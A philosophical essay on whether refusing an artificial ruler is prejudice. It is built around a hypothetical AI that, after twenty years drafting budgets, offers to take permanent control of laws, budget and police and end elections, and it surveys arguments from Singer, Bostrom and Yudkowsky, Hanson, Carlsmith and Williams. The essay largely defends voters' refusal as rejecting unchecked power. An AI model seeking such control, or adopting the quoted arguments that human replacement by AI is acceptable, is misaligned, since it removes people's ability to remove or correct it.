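# Is Preferring Human Rulers to Artificial Ones a Prejudice?

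## What the question asks

Political philosophers have long asked who has the right to rule. Artificial intelligence adds a new candidate, a machine better at governing than any human. Some people hold that refusing such a ruler because it is a machine is a prejudice like racism and sexism. Others reply that people who refuse it are rejecting unchecked power, which they would also reject in a human ruler.

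Suppose an artificial system has drafted a country's budgets and bills for twenty years. It took orders from elected ministers, who could overrule it but seldom did. Poverty fell by half in that time and the courts cleared their backlog, a record no other government has matched. The system now offers to take permanent control of the laws and the budget, and to command the police so that it can enforce its decisions. There would be no more elections. In a referendum, 70 per cent of voters refuse, though most of them do not dispute the system's record.

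The majority's critics argue that the machine governs better by every measure the voters themselves care about, so the only remaining objection is to its substrate, the material its mind runs on. They say silicon has no more to do with governing well than skin colour or sex does, and that men who kept women out of office were just as sure as these voters that they had a reason.

The majority's defenders point out that nobody could question this ruler, overturn its decisions or dismiss it. They argue that a people would be sensible to turn down even a brilliant general on those terms, and that refusing a machine for the same reason is not bigotry.

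### Rule and legitimacy

To rule is to make binding decisions for a population and have the power to enforce them. The system did not rule during its twenty years as a drafter, no matter how often ministers took its advice, but the offer would make it a ruler.

Legitimacy is the moral right to rule, which a government can lack even if it governs well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense from a descriptive one that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when its people believe in its authority. The referendum nearly settles the matter in Weber's sense, since the machine would start without that belief. It settles less in the normative sense, because majorities can be wrong, though it matters a great deal in a theory like John Locke's, in which nobody comes under another's political power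 without consenting to it.

How far a good record could make up for the missing consent depends partly on how legitimacy relates to justice. John Rawls held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes its order in the wrong way, even if the order is just. Rawls's view is more favorable to the machine's supporters, but only up to a point, because he thought justice requires equal political liberties, including the right to vote.

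### Bias and prejudice

A bias is a systematic tilt in judgement that the relevant reasons do not support. Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) analyses objectionable biases as systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. A referee who favours one team, for example, departs from a norm of impartiality. Coins and weather forecasts can also be biased, in a sense that implies no blame, and even a bias that deserves criticism may not wrong anyone.

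The definition is probably too wide. A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a referee who misapplies the same rule in the same way against both teams. He departs from the rules systematically but seems incompetent, not biased. The reviewer takes the mark of bias to be treating relevantly similar cases differently, which this referee does not do.

The dispute about machine rulers is mostly about which differences count as relevant. The voters are biased if they treat two equally qualified candidates differently and nothing about the candidates or the terms of the offer justifies it. Someone who thinks skill is the only qualification for ruling will therefore see bias in the result, while someone who thinks a ruler must also be removable will not. Kelly stresses that whether people call something biased depends in this way on their other views, so calling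 the voters biased doesn't by itself advance the argument.

A prejudice is a negative attitude to individuals because of their group, held without adequate grounds and resistant to evidence. The condition about resistance comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who, according to Vinten (2025), held that a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only when people keep it despite knowledge that undermines it. People are usually thought to be at fault for keeping it, but the philosopher Endre Begby disputes this. He defines prejudices as negatively charged stereotypes about a group, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Prejudice*. In *Prejudiced Belief*, he questions the assumption that evidence could never justify them.

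On Allport's definition, some of the 70 per cent may well be prejudiced. The definition fits a voter who says that machines always fail in a crisis and keeps saying it after hearing how the system's plans fared in twenty years of crises. It does not obviously fit a voter who accepts the whole record and still votes no, because the record contradicts nothing she believes. Begby's definition covers more cases but makes prejudice less blameworthy, so it is of little use to someone who wants to class the refusal with racism.

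### Discrimination, and what makes it wrong

Discrimination concerns treatment as well as attitude. On the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an act discriminates against someone when it disadvantages them because of a trait they have. This definition leaves open whether the act is wrong. It covers an employer firing a woman out of dislike for women, but it also covers a state refusing driving licences to anyone under 16, an example from Hellman's *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that few people would call an injustice.

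Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus, narrows the definition by requiring that the trait mark a socially salient group, one whose membership shapes how people deal with each other across many areas of life. Hellman (2014), in a review of his *Born Free and Equal?*, gives the example of an employer who turns Jane away. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, this is discrimination if the employer does it because she is a woman, but not if it is because of her freckles. Hellman doubts that he can exclude freckles without relying on a prior view of what makes discrimination wrong, which his definition is meant to avoid.

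Machines may or may not form a salient group yet, but it is harder to say whether they can be disadvantaged. An employee who loses her job is worse off in at least that respect, while a machine that loses a referendum is worse off only if things can go well or badly for it.

The main accounts of what makes discrimination wrong face the same difficulty. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. The standard counterexample is a sexist employer who fires a woman and hides his motive completely. As a result she gets a better-paid job, and women in general are unaffected. Many people think he still wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the case shows a bad character but no wrongful act. The referendum result does cause harm, since the country goes without its best available government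 and the poor lose most. But those losses fall on the citizens. The 30 per cent who voted yes may have a complaint against their neighbours, but not that they suffered discrimination.

The sexist employer's wrong is easier to explain as disrespect. Eidelson (2015) argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood, meaning their equality and autonomy. The employer discounts the woman's interests because of her sex, which is no reason to discount them. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, in an earlier version of this view, attributed the wrong to a false belief that the victim has lower moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen replied with a case of two experimenters who inflict the same pain on animals. Suppose that animals are our equals, but only one of the men believes it. The one who doesn't believe it does not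 seem more disrespectful than the other. If that is right, what a voter believes about the inner life of machines matters less than whether she gives their interests, if they have any, due weight.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them. A distinction demeans people when it expresses that they are less worthy of concern and respect, and the person drawing it has power over them. Context and convention determine what it expresses, whatever anyone intended, which is why a history of mistreatment matters so much. Kershnar's review, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, objects that a demeaning act need not violate any claim that the other person has. The condition about power is also open to doubt, since one student can apparently demean another who has just as much power.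 In the case of the referendum, Hellman's account gives the critics little support. Excluding machines from office continues no history of segregation, and it would be strange to say that voters use a position of power to demean a candidate for permanent power over them, although the voters do hold the power until they hand it over.

Some critics will say the voters' fault is simply that they passed over the best candidate. Hellman argues that merit cannot explain which distinctions are permissible, because what counts as merit for a post depends on which distinctions we already think permissible. If being qualified to rule includes answering to the public, then the machine on these terms was not the best candidate, however well it drafted budgets.

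Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, thinks it very unlikely that a single factor can explain what makes discrimination wrongful. Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose instead that all wrongful discrimination shares the flaw of being biased, in Kelly's sense. Their proposal would bring the two charges against the voters closer together, but it would not by itself show that the machine can be a victim.

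People can harm, disrespect or demean a machine only if it has moral status, which means that it matters for its own sake and that others can wrong it. Anyone who likens voters' refusal to accept a machine as ruler to racism has to defend the claim that the machine has moral status and show that the voters' reasons are bad, but someone who accuses the voters only of bias doesn't need the claim about moral status.

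### Whose interests count, who may rule, and who comes after

Moral status is one of several matters that get mixed up in arguments about machine rulers. It concerns how others should treat a machine, including whether its interests count and how much. Speciesism, which means giving interests more or less weight because of the species of the being that has them, is about moral status. Who may rule is a separate question about power over others. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) ask the general question of when it is right for one person or social body to rule over another.

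Whether a being's interests count is a separate question from whether it should govern. A newborn's interests count as much as anyone's, but nobody thinks newborns should hold office. Foreigners' interests count too, and few people think a parliament wrongs them by giving them no seats. A voter could believe that switching the machine off would gravely wrong it and still refuse its rule, while someone who believed it had no inner life could be glad to let it govern.

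Whether machines should replace humanity in the long run is another separate question. Machines could rule a flourishing human population for a thousand years, or they could remain after humans die out and rule nobody. Elon Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist during an argument, which was more about succession than government. The referendum is only about who may rule, and a person's views on the other two matters do not commit her to an answer.

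### The substitution test

The referendum result cannot show what the voters objected to, because they chose between elected humans and a machine that nobody could remove. These options differ in both the ruler's nature and the checks on its power. The substitution test, devised for this report, changes only one of these at a time to see whether the objection remains. The four resulting cases are a human ruler and a machine ruler, each with and without checks. The ruler governs equally well in all four, so the human ruler must have abilities no real person has.

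| Case | Who rules | What the ruled can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked human | A person as capable as the machine | Nothing: no elections, no appeals, no removal |
| Unchecked machine | The machine in the referendum | Nothing, as above |
| Accountable human | The same person | Demand reasons, contest decisions, impose sanctions, remove the ruler |
| Accountable machine | The same machine | The same four things, supposing that they work |

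A voter who rejects unchecked rulers and accepts accountable ones, whether human or artificial, objects to dictatorship. Her answers do not depend on whether the ruler is a machine, so the charge of prejudice does not apply to her. She objects to what political philosophers call domination, which is being subject to another's power to interfere at will.

A voter who rejects only the two machines, and would accept the human dictator, objects to the ruler's nature. He needs to give a further reason, since "because it is a machine" only restates his objection. He may have a good one, such as a special duty to his own kind or solid grounds for distrust.

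Many people would presumably accept only the accountable human. Their answers are harder to interpret, because they may object to both unchecked power and machines, or they may doubt that any check on a machine would hold. Asking whether they would change their minds if the checks were certain to work helps distinguish these reasons. The table assumes that certainty, but an actual voter has every right to question it.

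The test resembles the "but for" test that lawyers and philosophers use to detect discrimination. Under that test, a woman's firing was discriminatory if she would have kept her job but for being a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several weaknesses of this test, including that it can fail when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose a sexist boss fires a woman whom a higher manager would have fired anyway for leaking secrets. The boss discriminated, even though her sex made no difference to the outcome. Similarly, a voter who dislikes both machines and dictators will refuse an unchecked ruler whether it is a machine or a human. That comparison alone would make her look indifferent to the ruler's nature. Her answer about the accountable machine reveals her dislike of machines, which is why the test needs all four cases.

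The other weakness is harder to repair. The philosopher Lily Hu points out that the "but for" test involves changing one trait and holding the rest fixed, but doesn't specify what belongs to the trait. If a boss fires a woman for refusing his advances, whether a man in her place would have kept his job depends on whether we imagine the boss attracted to him too. Swapping a human for a machine raises the same problem. A human dictator sleeps, needs soldiers who will obey, and eventually dies, and death has ended many tyrannies that nothing else could. Mortality could count as part of a ruler's nature or as the last check on its power, and the test gives us no way to decide. So a voter who would accept the human dictator but not the machine may be thinking about how long each would last. A fair comparison would give the human an equally endless reign, perhaps through a line of chosen heirs,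 and ask the voter again. If he now refuses the human as well, he was objecting to power that never ends.

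## The argument that the preference is a prejudice

The charge of prejudice is most plausible against the voter who would accept a human dictator but neither of the two machines.

1. A being's species or substrate is not in itself a reason to treat it worse.
2. Public office should go to the best qualified candidate.
3. The machine is the best qualified candidate.
4. Therefore, refusing the machine because it is a machine is prejudice.

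This argument combines premises from different writers, most of whom were not writing about government. A premise that works well in arguments about animals or moral status may not work in one about public office.

### Where the premises come from

The premise about species goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" famous. Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests requires us to give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect. If a blow would hurt a pig and a child equally, the pig's pain counts as much as the child's. Singer thinks that someone who discounts the pig's pain because it is a pig's makes the same mistake as a racist who discounts the pain of people of another race. The principle applies only to beings with interests, and Singer thinks only beings that can suffer or enjoy things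 have interests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both best known for warning about superintelligent AI, extend the idea to machines in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" have the same moral status if they differ only in the substrate they run on. They suggest that rejecting this principle would be similar to racism, since substrate has no more fundamental moral significance than skin colour. They apply the same reasoning to origins in a companion principle, under which a being's moral status doesn't depend on whether someone designed it.

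Both principles are about moral status, and neither mentions holding political office. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also allow that substrate can matter when it affects what a being can do or feel, and they don't claim that a digital computer could be conscious. Read strictly, their principle doesn't cover the machine in the referendum, because the principle compares beings with the same functionality and this machine governs better than any human. A supporter could reply that extra ability shouldn't lower the machine's moral status. That seems right, but it is a further claim, and it leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

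The premise that office should go to the best qualified is older. Article 6 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) opened public posts to all citizens, with no distinctions except ability, virtue and talent. Its drafters were attacking a system in which nobles held offices by birth. Whether greater competence gives anyone a right to rule is a large question, but we can assume for now that the premise is true.

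Even then, the machine may not be the best qualified. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list qualities we want in anyone who performs a social function, including responsibility, transparency, predictability and resistance to corruption. They point out that judges follow precedent, though an engineer may see no sense in it, because people can only plan their lives around decisions they can foresee. Human officials have to meet these standards too, so a voter who applies them to a machine is not singling it out. The machine's twenty years of drafting may show that it is predictable, but they are much weaker evidence of responsibility, because ministers took the blame when something went wrong.

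### How people have used the charge

The best-known example of this charge came from Larry Page, at Elon Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, dates the party to 2013. Tegmark (2017), a physicist who was a guest, gives July 18, 2015 in *Life 3.0*. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who interviewed two people who were there, also put it in July 2015 in *Ego, fear and money*. The later date has better support, though Page and Musk argued about AI so often that they may have had this quarrel more than once.

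The accounts agree more closely on what the two men argued about. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace humans or even wipe them out. In Isaacson's telling, Page answered that this would just be the next stage of evolution, and that consciousness in a machine would be as valuable as consciousness in a person. Tegmark took Page's accusation to mean that Musk treated some life forms as inferior merely because they were made of silicon. This reading is almost exactly the premise about substrate. Musk has since embraced the label, telling Fox News "I'm fully a specist," according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

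It is less clear how far Page would have gone. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk testified in his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk had an obvious interest in that version, since he was telling the court that the quarrel was why OpenAI existed. Tegmark remembers Page holding a milder view, that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free.

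Metz and colleagues report that Page predicted many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. This was the closest the two men came to discussing government, but winning a competition for resources doesn't qualify the winner to govern.

The blogger Scott Alexander answers Page in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, yet Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans. He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if it didn't use force. This is a good defence of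 Musk, but it helps the voters less, because the machine in the referendum asked for their permission instead of using force.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, directs the charge at people who want to delay AI development because it might lead to human extinction. Many of them argue, as utilitarians, that losing all future value would be so bad that even slightly reducing its probability is worth a long delay. Barnett replies that this argument works better for an asteroid, which could leave nothing behind, than for AI, because AIs that replaced us might build a civilization as valuable as ours. He concludes that people who treat the two outcomes as equally catastrophic must care about the human species as a category, which an impartial utilitarian should not do. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

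Barnett grants that utilitarians could argue that AIs won't be conscious or will have worse goals, but he thinks the people he is criticising rarely do so. They could reply that nobody knows what an AI civilization would be worth, and that Barnett hasn't shown it would be worth as much as ours. He is accusing utilitarians of inconsistency, and that accusation doesn't apply to a voter who never claimed to be impartial between humans and machines. Such a voter can want humans to keep making the laws without having any view about the value of the distant future.

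In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people's readiness to treat AIs as outsiders is partly fear of change and partly prejudice, since some people recoil from the idea of "a metal mind". He thinks AIs may gradually and lawfully come to hold more of the world's wealth, until humans are no longer at the centre of running civilization. Many critics, he says, find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their positions fairly, under the rules that now decide which humans run things.

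This applies the premise about qualifications to machines, and it has some force against changing the rules just because machines had started to win. But Hanson imagines many AIs competing under laws that restrain them. No rule that democracies now use would put one candidate permanently in charge of the laws, the budget and the police, so the machine's offer would fail his own standard of fairness.

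Hanson offers evidence for the charge in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, which he wrote after more than a dozen recorded conversations about the dangers of AI. He says that people who favour their own race, gender or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. He sees the same pattern in people who favour humans over AIs, and argues that partiality best explains why these views go together. The evidence is weak because it consists mainly of his impressions, and he concedes that seeing differences can cause partiality as well as result from it. Someone who began with good evidence that AIs were dangerous would probably end up with many of the same views.

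In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps: people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have worse values; those expectations are false; so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on whether the expectations are false, and that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will learn to do human jobs to the conclusion that they will have roughly human values. It isn't bigotry to fear someone who likes to murder. If people have good grounds for distrusting machines, which is a separate question, the charge of prejudice fails.

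Someone can accept that substrate doesn't affect moral status and still strongly oppose powerful machines. Yudkowsky helped formulate that principle, but as Hanson notes in Quillette, he has also called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

### What the history of exclusion proves

The charge is more persuasive because people have so often been wrong about who is fit to govern. Those who kept women and religious minorities out of office usually said they were protecting good government, and many probably believed it.

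English laws of the 1670s barred Catholics from public office and then from Parliament, largely on the ground that they owed their loyalty to the Pope. Parliament admitted them in 1829, and they did not put the country under the Pope's control. Jews waited longer. The City of London elected the banker Lionel de Rothschild in 1847, but he couldn't take his seat until 1858 because the oath required him to swear "on the true faith of a Christian".

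The usual objection to women in politics was that they lacked competence. The French Declaration had opened offices to people of talent, but in practice only to men, and in 1791 the playwright Olympe de Gouges published her own version that included women. In 1889, the novelist Mary Ward and about a hundred other women signed *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*, which argued that women lacked the experience to decide questions of war, foreign policy and finance.

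John Stuart Mill gave the best answer to this in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He argued that nobody could know what women were able to do while law and custom prevented them from trying. If women could not do a job, there was no need to forbid it, because competition would keep them out. He added that history had fewer reigning queens than kings, but that a larger proportion of the queens had shown a talent for ruling. People who knew about Elizabeth I and still insisted that women could not govern held that belief despite the evidence, which makes their reasons look like rationalizations.

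Voters who reject a machine ruler because they doubt its competence or loyalty should therefore ask themselves what would change their minds. But the history doesn't show that all such reasons are bad. A country is right, for example, to refuse to appoint a foreign government's paid agent as defence minister because it doubts the agent's loyalty.

The excluded women and Catholics also lived under laws they had no part in making, and they wanted to hold the same offices as other citizens, on the same terms. The office proposed for the machine, however, is one that nobody in the country has ever held. Mill's argument would support letting the machine stand for an ordinary office and judging the results. It wouldn't support giving the machine permanent control, because he relied on competition to correct mistakes, and permanent control would end that competition.

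### From counting interests to holding office

Opponents of women's rights used to claim that the arguments for those rights would apply equally to animals. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights, in which he treated that conclusion as absurd. Singer discusses the parody at the start of *Animal Liberation* and replies that equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. Dogs can't vote, so talking about their right to vote is as pointless as talking about a man's right to an abortion.

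The example of the dog, like that of newborns, shows that a being can have interests without being fit for office, but only because a dog can't govern. The machine can, so its supporters could say that the reason for excluding dogs doesn't apply to it, and that the only reason left to exclude it is its substrate.

However, an office is a power over other people and is supposed to benefit them, just as a surgeon's job is supposed to benefit her patients. If the machine has an interest in ruling, equal consideration requires us to count it, but also to count the interests of the millions it would rule, which will almost always matter more. For a utilitarian like Singer, those interests might well favour the machine, since it halved poverty as a drafter and might do even better as a ruler. But the argument would then be that the machine should rule for the sake of the humans, which would work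 just as well if the machine had no interests.

Carlsmith argues more generally that ethics has to explain why we may own a laptop but not a slave, and why a Furby, a talking toy, should not get a vote just because someone has programmed it to say "Biden". One obvious difference between the toy and a citizen is that whoever programmed the toys could decide the election. The same objection would apply to a human whose opinions someone else could install, so it doesn't depend on what the toy is made of. A voter who refuses to elect a machine needs to point to a difference of this kind, one that matters to holding power.

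### Two readings of the charge

The argument can mean two different things, depending on who is supposed to suffer from the refusal.

On one reading, the voters wrong the machine. The machine would then need some claim to the office as well as moral status, which any comparison with racism requires. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common criteria for moral status, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pain. Sapience is a group of capacities associated with higher intelligence, such as the ability to respond to reasons. They think a machine with both, at the level of a normal adult, would have the same moral status as a human. A brilliant record in government is good evidence of something like sapience but very little evidence of sentience.

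The claim to office is also doubtful, because candidates are entitled to fair consideration but not to victory. A woman who loses because voters think women are unfit to govern has a complaint, even though nobody owed her the seat. If the machine had moral status, it could make the same complaint against a voter who considered only its substrate, but not against one who studied its offer and disliked the terms.

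On the other reading, the refusal is simply an error that deprives people of good government. A patient who refuses a life-saving drug because it came from a laboratory rather than a plant is making a mistake, but she isn't wronging the drug. If she refuses it on behalf of her child, she may be wronging the child. Similarly, a voter whose dislike of silicon keeps others in poverty may be wronging them, whatever the machine is like inside.

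Treating the refusal of a machine ruler as a mistake that harms the public requires no theory of machine minds, but it depends heavily on the claim that the machine would govern best. It also weakens the comparison with sexism. Keeping women out of office deprived the public of talent, as Mill complained, but it also wronged the women, which was worse. On this reading, only the loss to the public applies to machines. Critics who cite the machine's excellent record and then call the refusal "speciesist" are using evidence that voters made a harmful mistake to accuse them of wronging the machine.

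### Job requirements and free votes

Discrimination law offers a useful comparison because it sometimes lets employers require a trait they must normally ignore. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows this if the nature of the work requires the trait and insisting on it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A women's refuge, for example, may be able to hire only women as counsellors. American law has a similar exception for sex, religion and national origin, but not for race.

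Customers' preferences do not usually justify excluding a group from a job. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline defended its policy of hiring only women as cabin attendants by arguing that passengers preferred them. The appeals court rejected this argument because the airline's essential business was to transport passengers safely, and men could help with that too. By the same reasoning, voters who want to require rulers to be human need a reason beyond their own preference. If the reason is that a ruler should live under its own laws or be open to punishment, then those should be the requirements, and a machine that met them would qualify. The wish to be ruled by one's own kind is harder to replace with a narrower requirement, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to our species needed no deeper justification.

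But employment law doesn't govern elections. The main American statute on job discrimination excludes elected officials from its definition of an employee, and the British Act excludes political offices. Voters don't have to give reasons, and the secret ballot means nobody can make them. The United States Constitution forbids religious tests for federal office, but people could still vote against John F. Kennedy in 1960 because he was a Catholic.

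The voters in the referendum were therefore free to refuse the machine for any reason or none. This doesn't answer the charge of prejudice, since someone who voted against Kennedy only because of his religion had a right to do so but was still a bigot. But the voters turned down only one candidate, on one set of terms. A law that barred machines from every office, on any terms, would be harder to justify, because it would also exclude a machine that voters wanted and could remove. The US Constitution similarly allows only natural-born citizens to become president. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was born in Austria, governed California for seven years but was not eligible for the presidency. Defenders of the rule usually say that it protects the office from foreign influence, and critics reply that voters could judge that risk for themselves.

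## Loyalty to one's own kind

A voter who would accept a human dictator but not the machine, even with every check on it in place, can still say that humans should rule humans because they are his own kind. Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this sort of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after he died in 2003. Most of the lecture is about animals and Peter Singer's attack on speciesism, which Williams rejects. But it ends with a story about benevolent aliens who want to run human societies, which is very close to the case of the machine.

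### Mattering to us

Williams begins with what it could mean to call human beings important. Renaissance writers thought humans mattered to the universe as a whole, either because they were its most perfect creatures or because God cared that they had fallen. Williams thinks this idea is no longer credible. But if there is no cosmic point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. He suspects Bertrand Russell of mistakenly thinking them unimportant in this sense, because Russell dwelt on how small and short-lived we are. Williams prefers the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

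That leaves our own point of view, from which human beings matter a great deal. Someone who saves a child before a dog may be acting only on the fact that children are more important to us, without believing that the child is more important independently of anyone's point of view.

The appeal to loyalty answers critics who think favouring humans rests on a superstition about our place in the universe. Other critics say the preference needs a reason and has none. They think "because it's human" is no better a reason for choosing a ruler than "because he's white" is for giving a man a job.

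Williams replies that few racists have actually thought someone's race was reason enough to exclude them. At first they excluded people without explanation, and when challenged, they claimed that those people had weak intellects or bad characters. These claims were false and served to prop up the system, but each was at least the kind of claim that could be a reason. By contrast, people openly give "It's a human being" as a reason, as they do when they talk about human rights, and they don't support it with anything further. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

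He doubts we could support it with anything else. We could mention language, culture and technology, but then we would have to explain why it is better for these to flourish than for insects to flourish, and in the end we could only say that we care about them more. He thinks the same is true of self-awareness and rationality, which Singer would put in place of species.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist and one of Williams's main critics, replies that people can care about such properties without believing in a cosmic order. They can appeal to what humans already value and to the badness of suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but concedes part of this. He says Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality and doesn't care about species. Williams can only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his.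 That is enough to show that loyalty to humanity isn't irrational merely because it lacks a deeper justification, but it doesn't give anyone who lacks the loyalty a reason to acquire it.

Savulescu also objects that racists offered rationalizations only by an accident of history. A racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason and stop there. Williams allows that the difference in structure doesn't prove that the human prejudice isn't a prejudice. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu later suggested, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, that the difference arises because the only creatures who can understand the claim "this is a human being" are the ones who benefit from it. The victims of racism could ask for a justification, and did, but cows can't.

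Williams had noticed this too. He says that oppressed people win their freedom partly by speaking for themselves, but animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. He adds that a white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced.

All this makes the loyalty defence harder to use against a machine than against a cow. A system that drafts budgets and bills can presumably ask why it lost the referendum. A voter who answers "because you're a machine" is in the same position as a racist who was asked for the first time to explain himself. The voter may have a much better explanation, but he now has to give one.

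### The aliens who want to help

Williams agrees that creatures who could answer back would raise a new kind of question, and he imagines several kinds of such creatures. If aliens came to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should fight. Others might be benevolent but revolting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and might want to live with us "rather closely".

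The aliens hardest to refuse are pleasant to look at, extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceable societies much more successfully than we have, and have found that they need to run them, because too much cultural autonomy or self-assertion by any one species leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities.

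Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would rally under a slogan like "Defend humanity", which he compares to the cause of Basque separatism. One can disagree with Basque separatists and still see that they are making an ethical appeal to group loyalty. In the alien case, the group is the species. His main lesson is that we already have the concept of loyalty to our species and use it whenever we give special consideration to human beings. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species.

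The collaborators would presumably appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens. Williams doesn't think such principles would automatically favour the collaborators. Perhaps humans and aliens would be too different to live together, and could at best agree not to attack each other. But if they had to live together, the aliens' long experience might show that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice, and then the collaborators would be right by the principles they share with the aliens.

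Williams then supposes that the aliens, still fair and farsighted, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators might have to agree with that too. If they were reluctant, how could they be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice? Williams says that the only question left at this point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

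Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if it were the only way, he says, we should reject the instinct to side with our species, just as we should reject the instinct to side with our tribe.

Savulescu answers less directly, saying that self-interest can justify resisting the aliens because people sometimes have most reason to desert their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance by those principles. Grau admires Singer's candour more but doubts that argument will ever settle the matter, because Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams meant as an objection.

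Singer is right that it is dangerous to treat "Which side are you on?" as the final question, since any gang can ask it, and Williams is right that few people could live by Singer's answer. The voters in the referendum don't have to choose between them, because refusing to be killed is much easier to justify than refusing to be governed. Someone who believes in universal principles can hold that killing people who want to live wrongs them without taking any particular view on who should set the budget. Williams's slide from rule to extermination is a problem only for someone who has promised to accept whatever an impartial expert recommends.

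### Swapping the aliens for humans

Unlike an ordinary government, Williams's aliens belong to another species, don't ask for consent, and plan to alter the people they govern. The substitution test requires changing only the species.

Suppose a human empire that keeps the peace far better than its neighbours annexes one of them, for the neighbour's own good, and announces that it will painlessly remove whatever in the local culture causes trouble. Most people would resist this too, and they wouldn't need to mention species. Williams comes close to saying this when he calls the alien situation familiar because it resembles that of a human group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. His story illustrates that people don't want outsiders to take them over and remake them. That is a good reason to resist, but it isn't loyalty to humanity, since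 it applies equally to the empire.

Grau objects that Savulescu reads Williams's story as if the aliens would remove only our prejudice in favour of our own species, when in the story they would remove much more. The objection is fair, but if the story persuades us largely because the aliens would brainwash us, then its effect depends less on their being aliens.

To see what loyalty to the species contributes on its own, we would have to remove the brainwashing and restore the checks, so that the aliens stand for election every five years, leave our customs alone and go home if they lose. This is the version of the case that matters for the accountable machine. Some people would still vote against the best alien candidate because it wasn't human. Williams gives these people a concept that describes their attitude and shows that the concept is coherent, but he offers very little argument that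 they should act on it in a case like this. He accepts that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty.

### Who belongs to the kind

Savulescu thinks loyalty to a species is loyalty to something arbitrary. Being human, he says, is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and neither has any moral significance. He asks us to imagine discovering that half of all humans were based on silicon instead of carbon. They would be the same friends and colleagues we had always known. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species can't be what we care about.

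Grau agrees that we wouldn't be bothered, but he thinks this is because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. In his view, the idea of a human being that matters in ethics is an everyday one that is older than genetics and has values built into it. Grau notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind.

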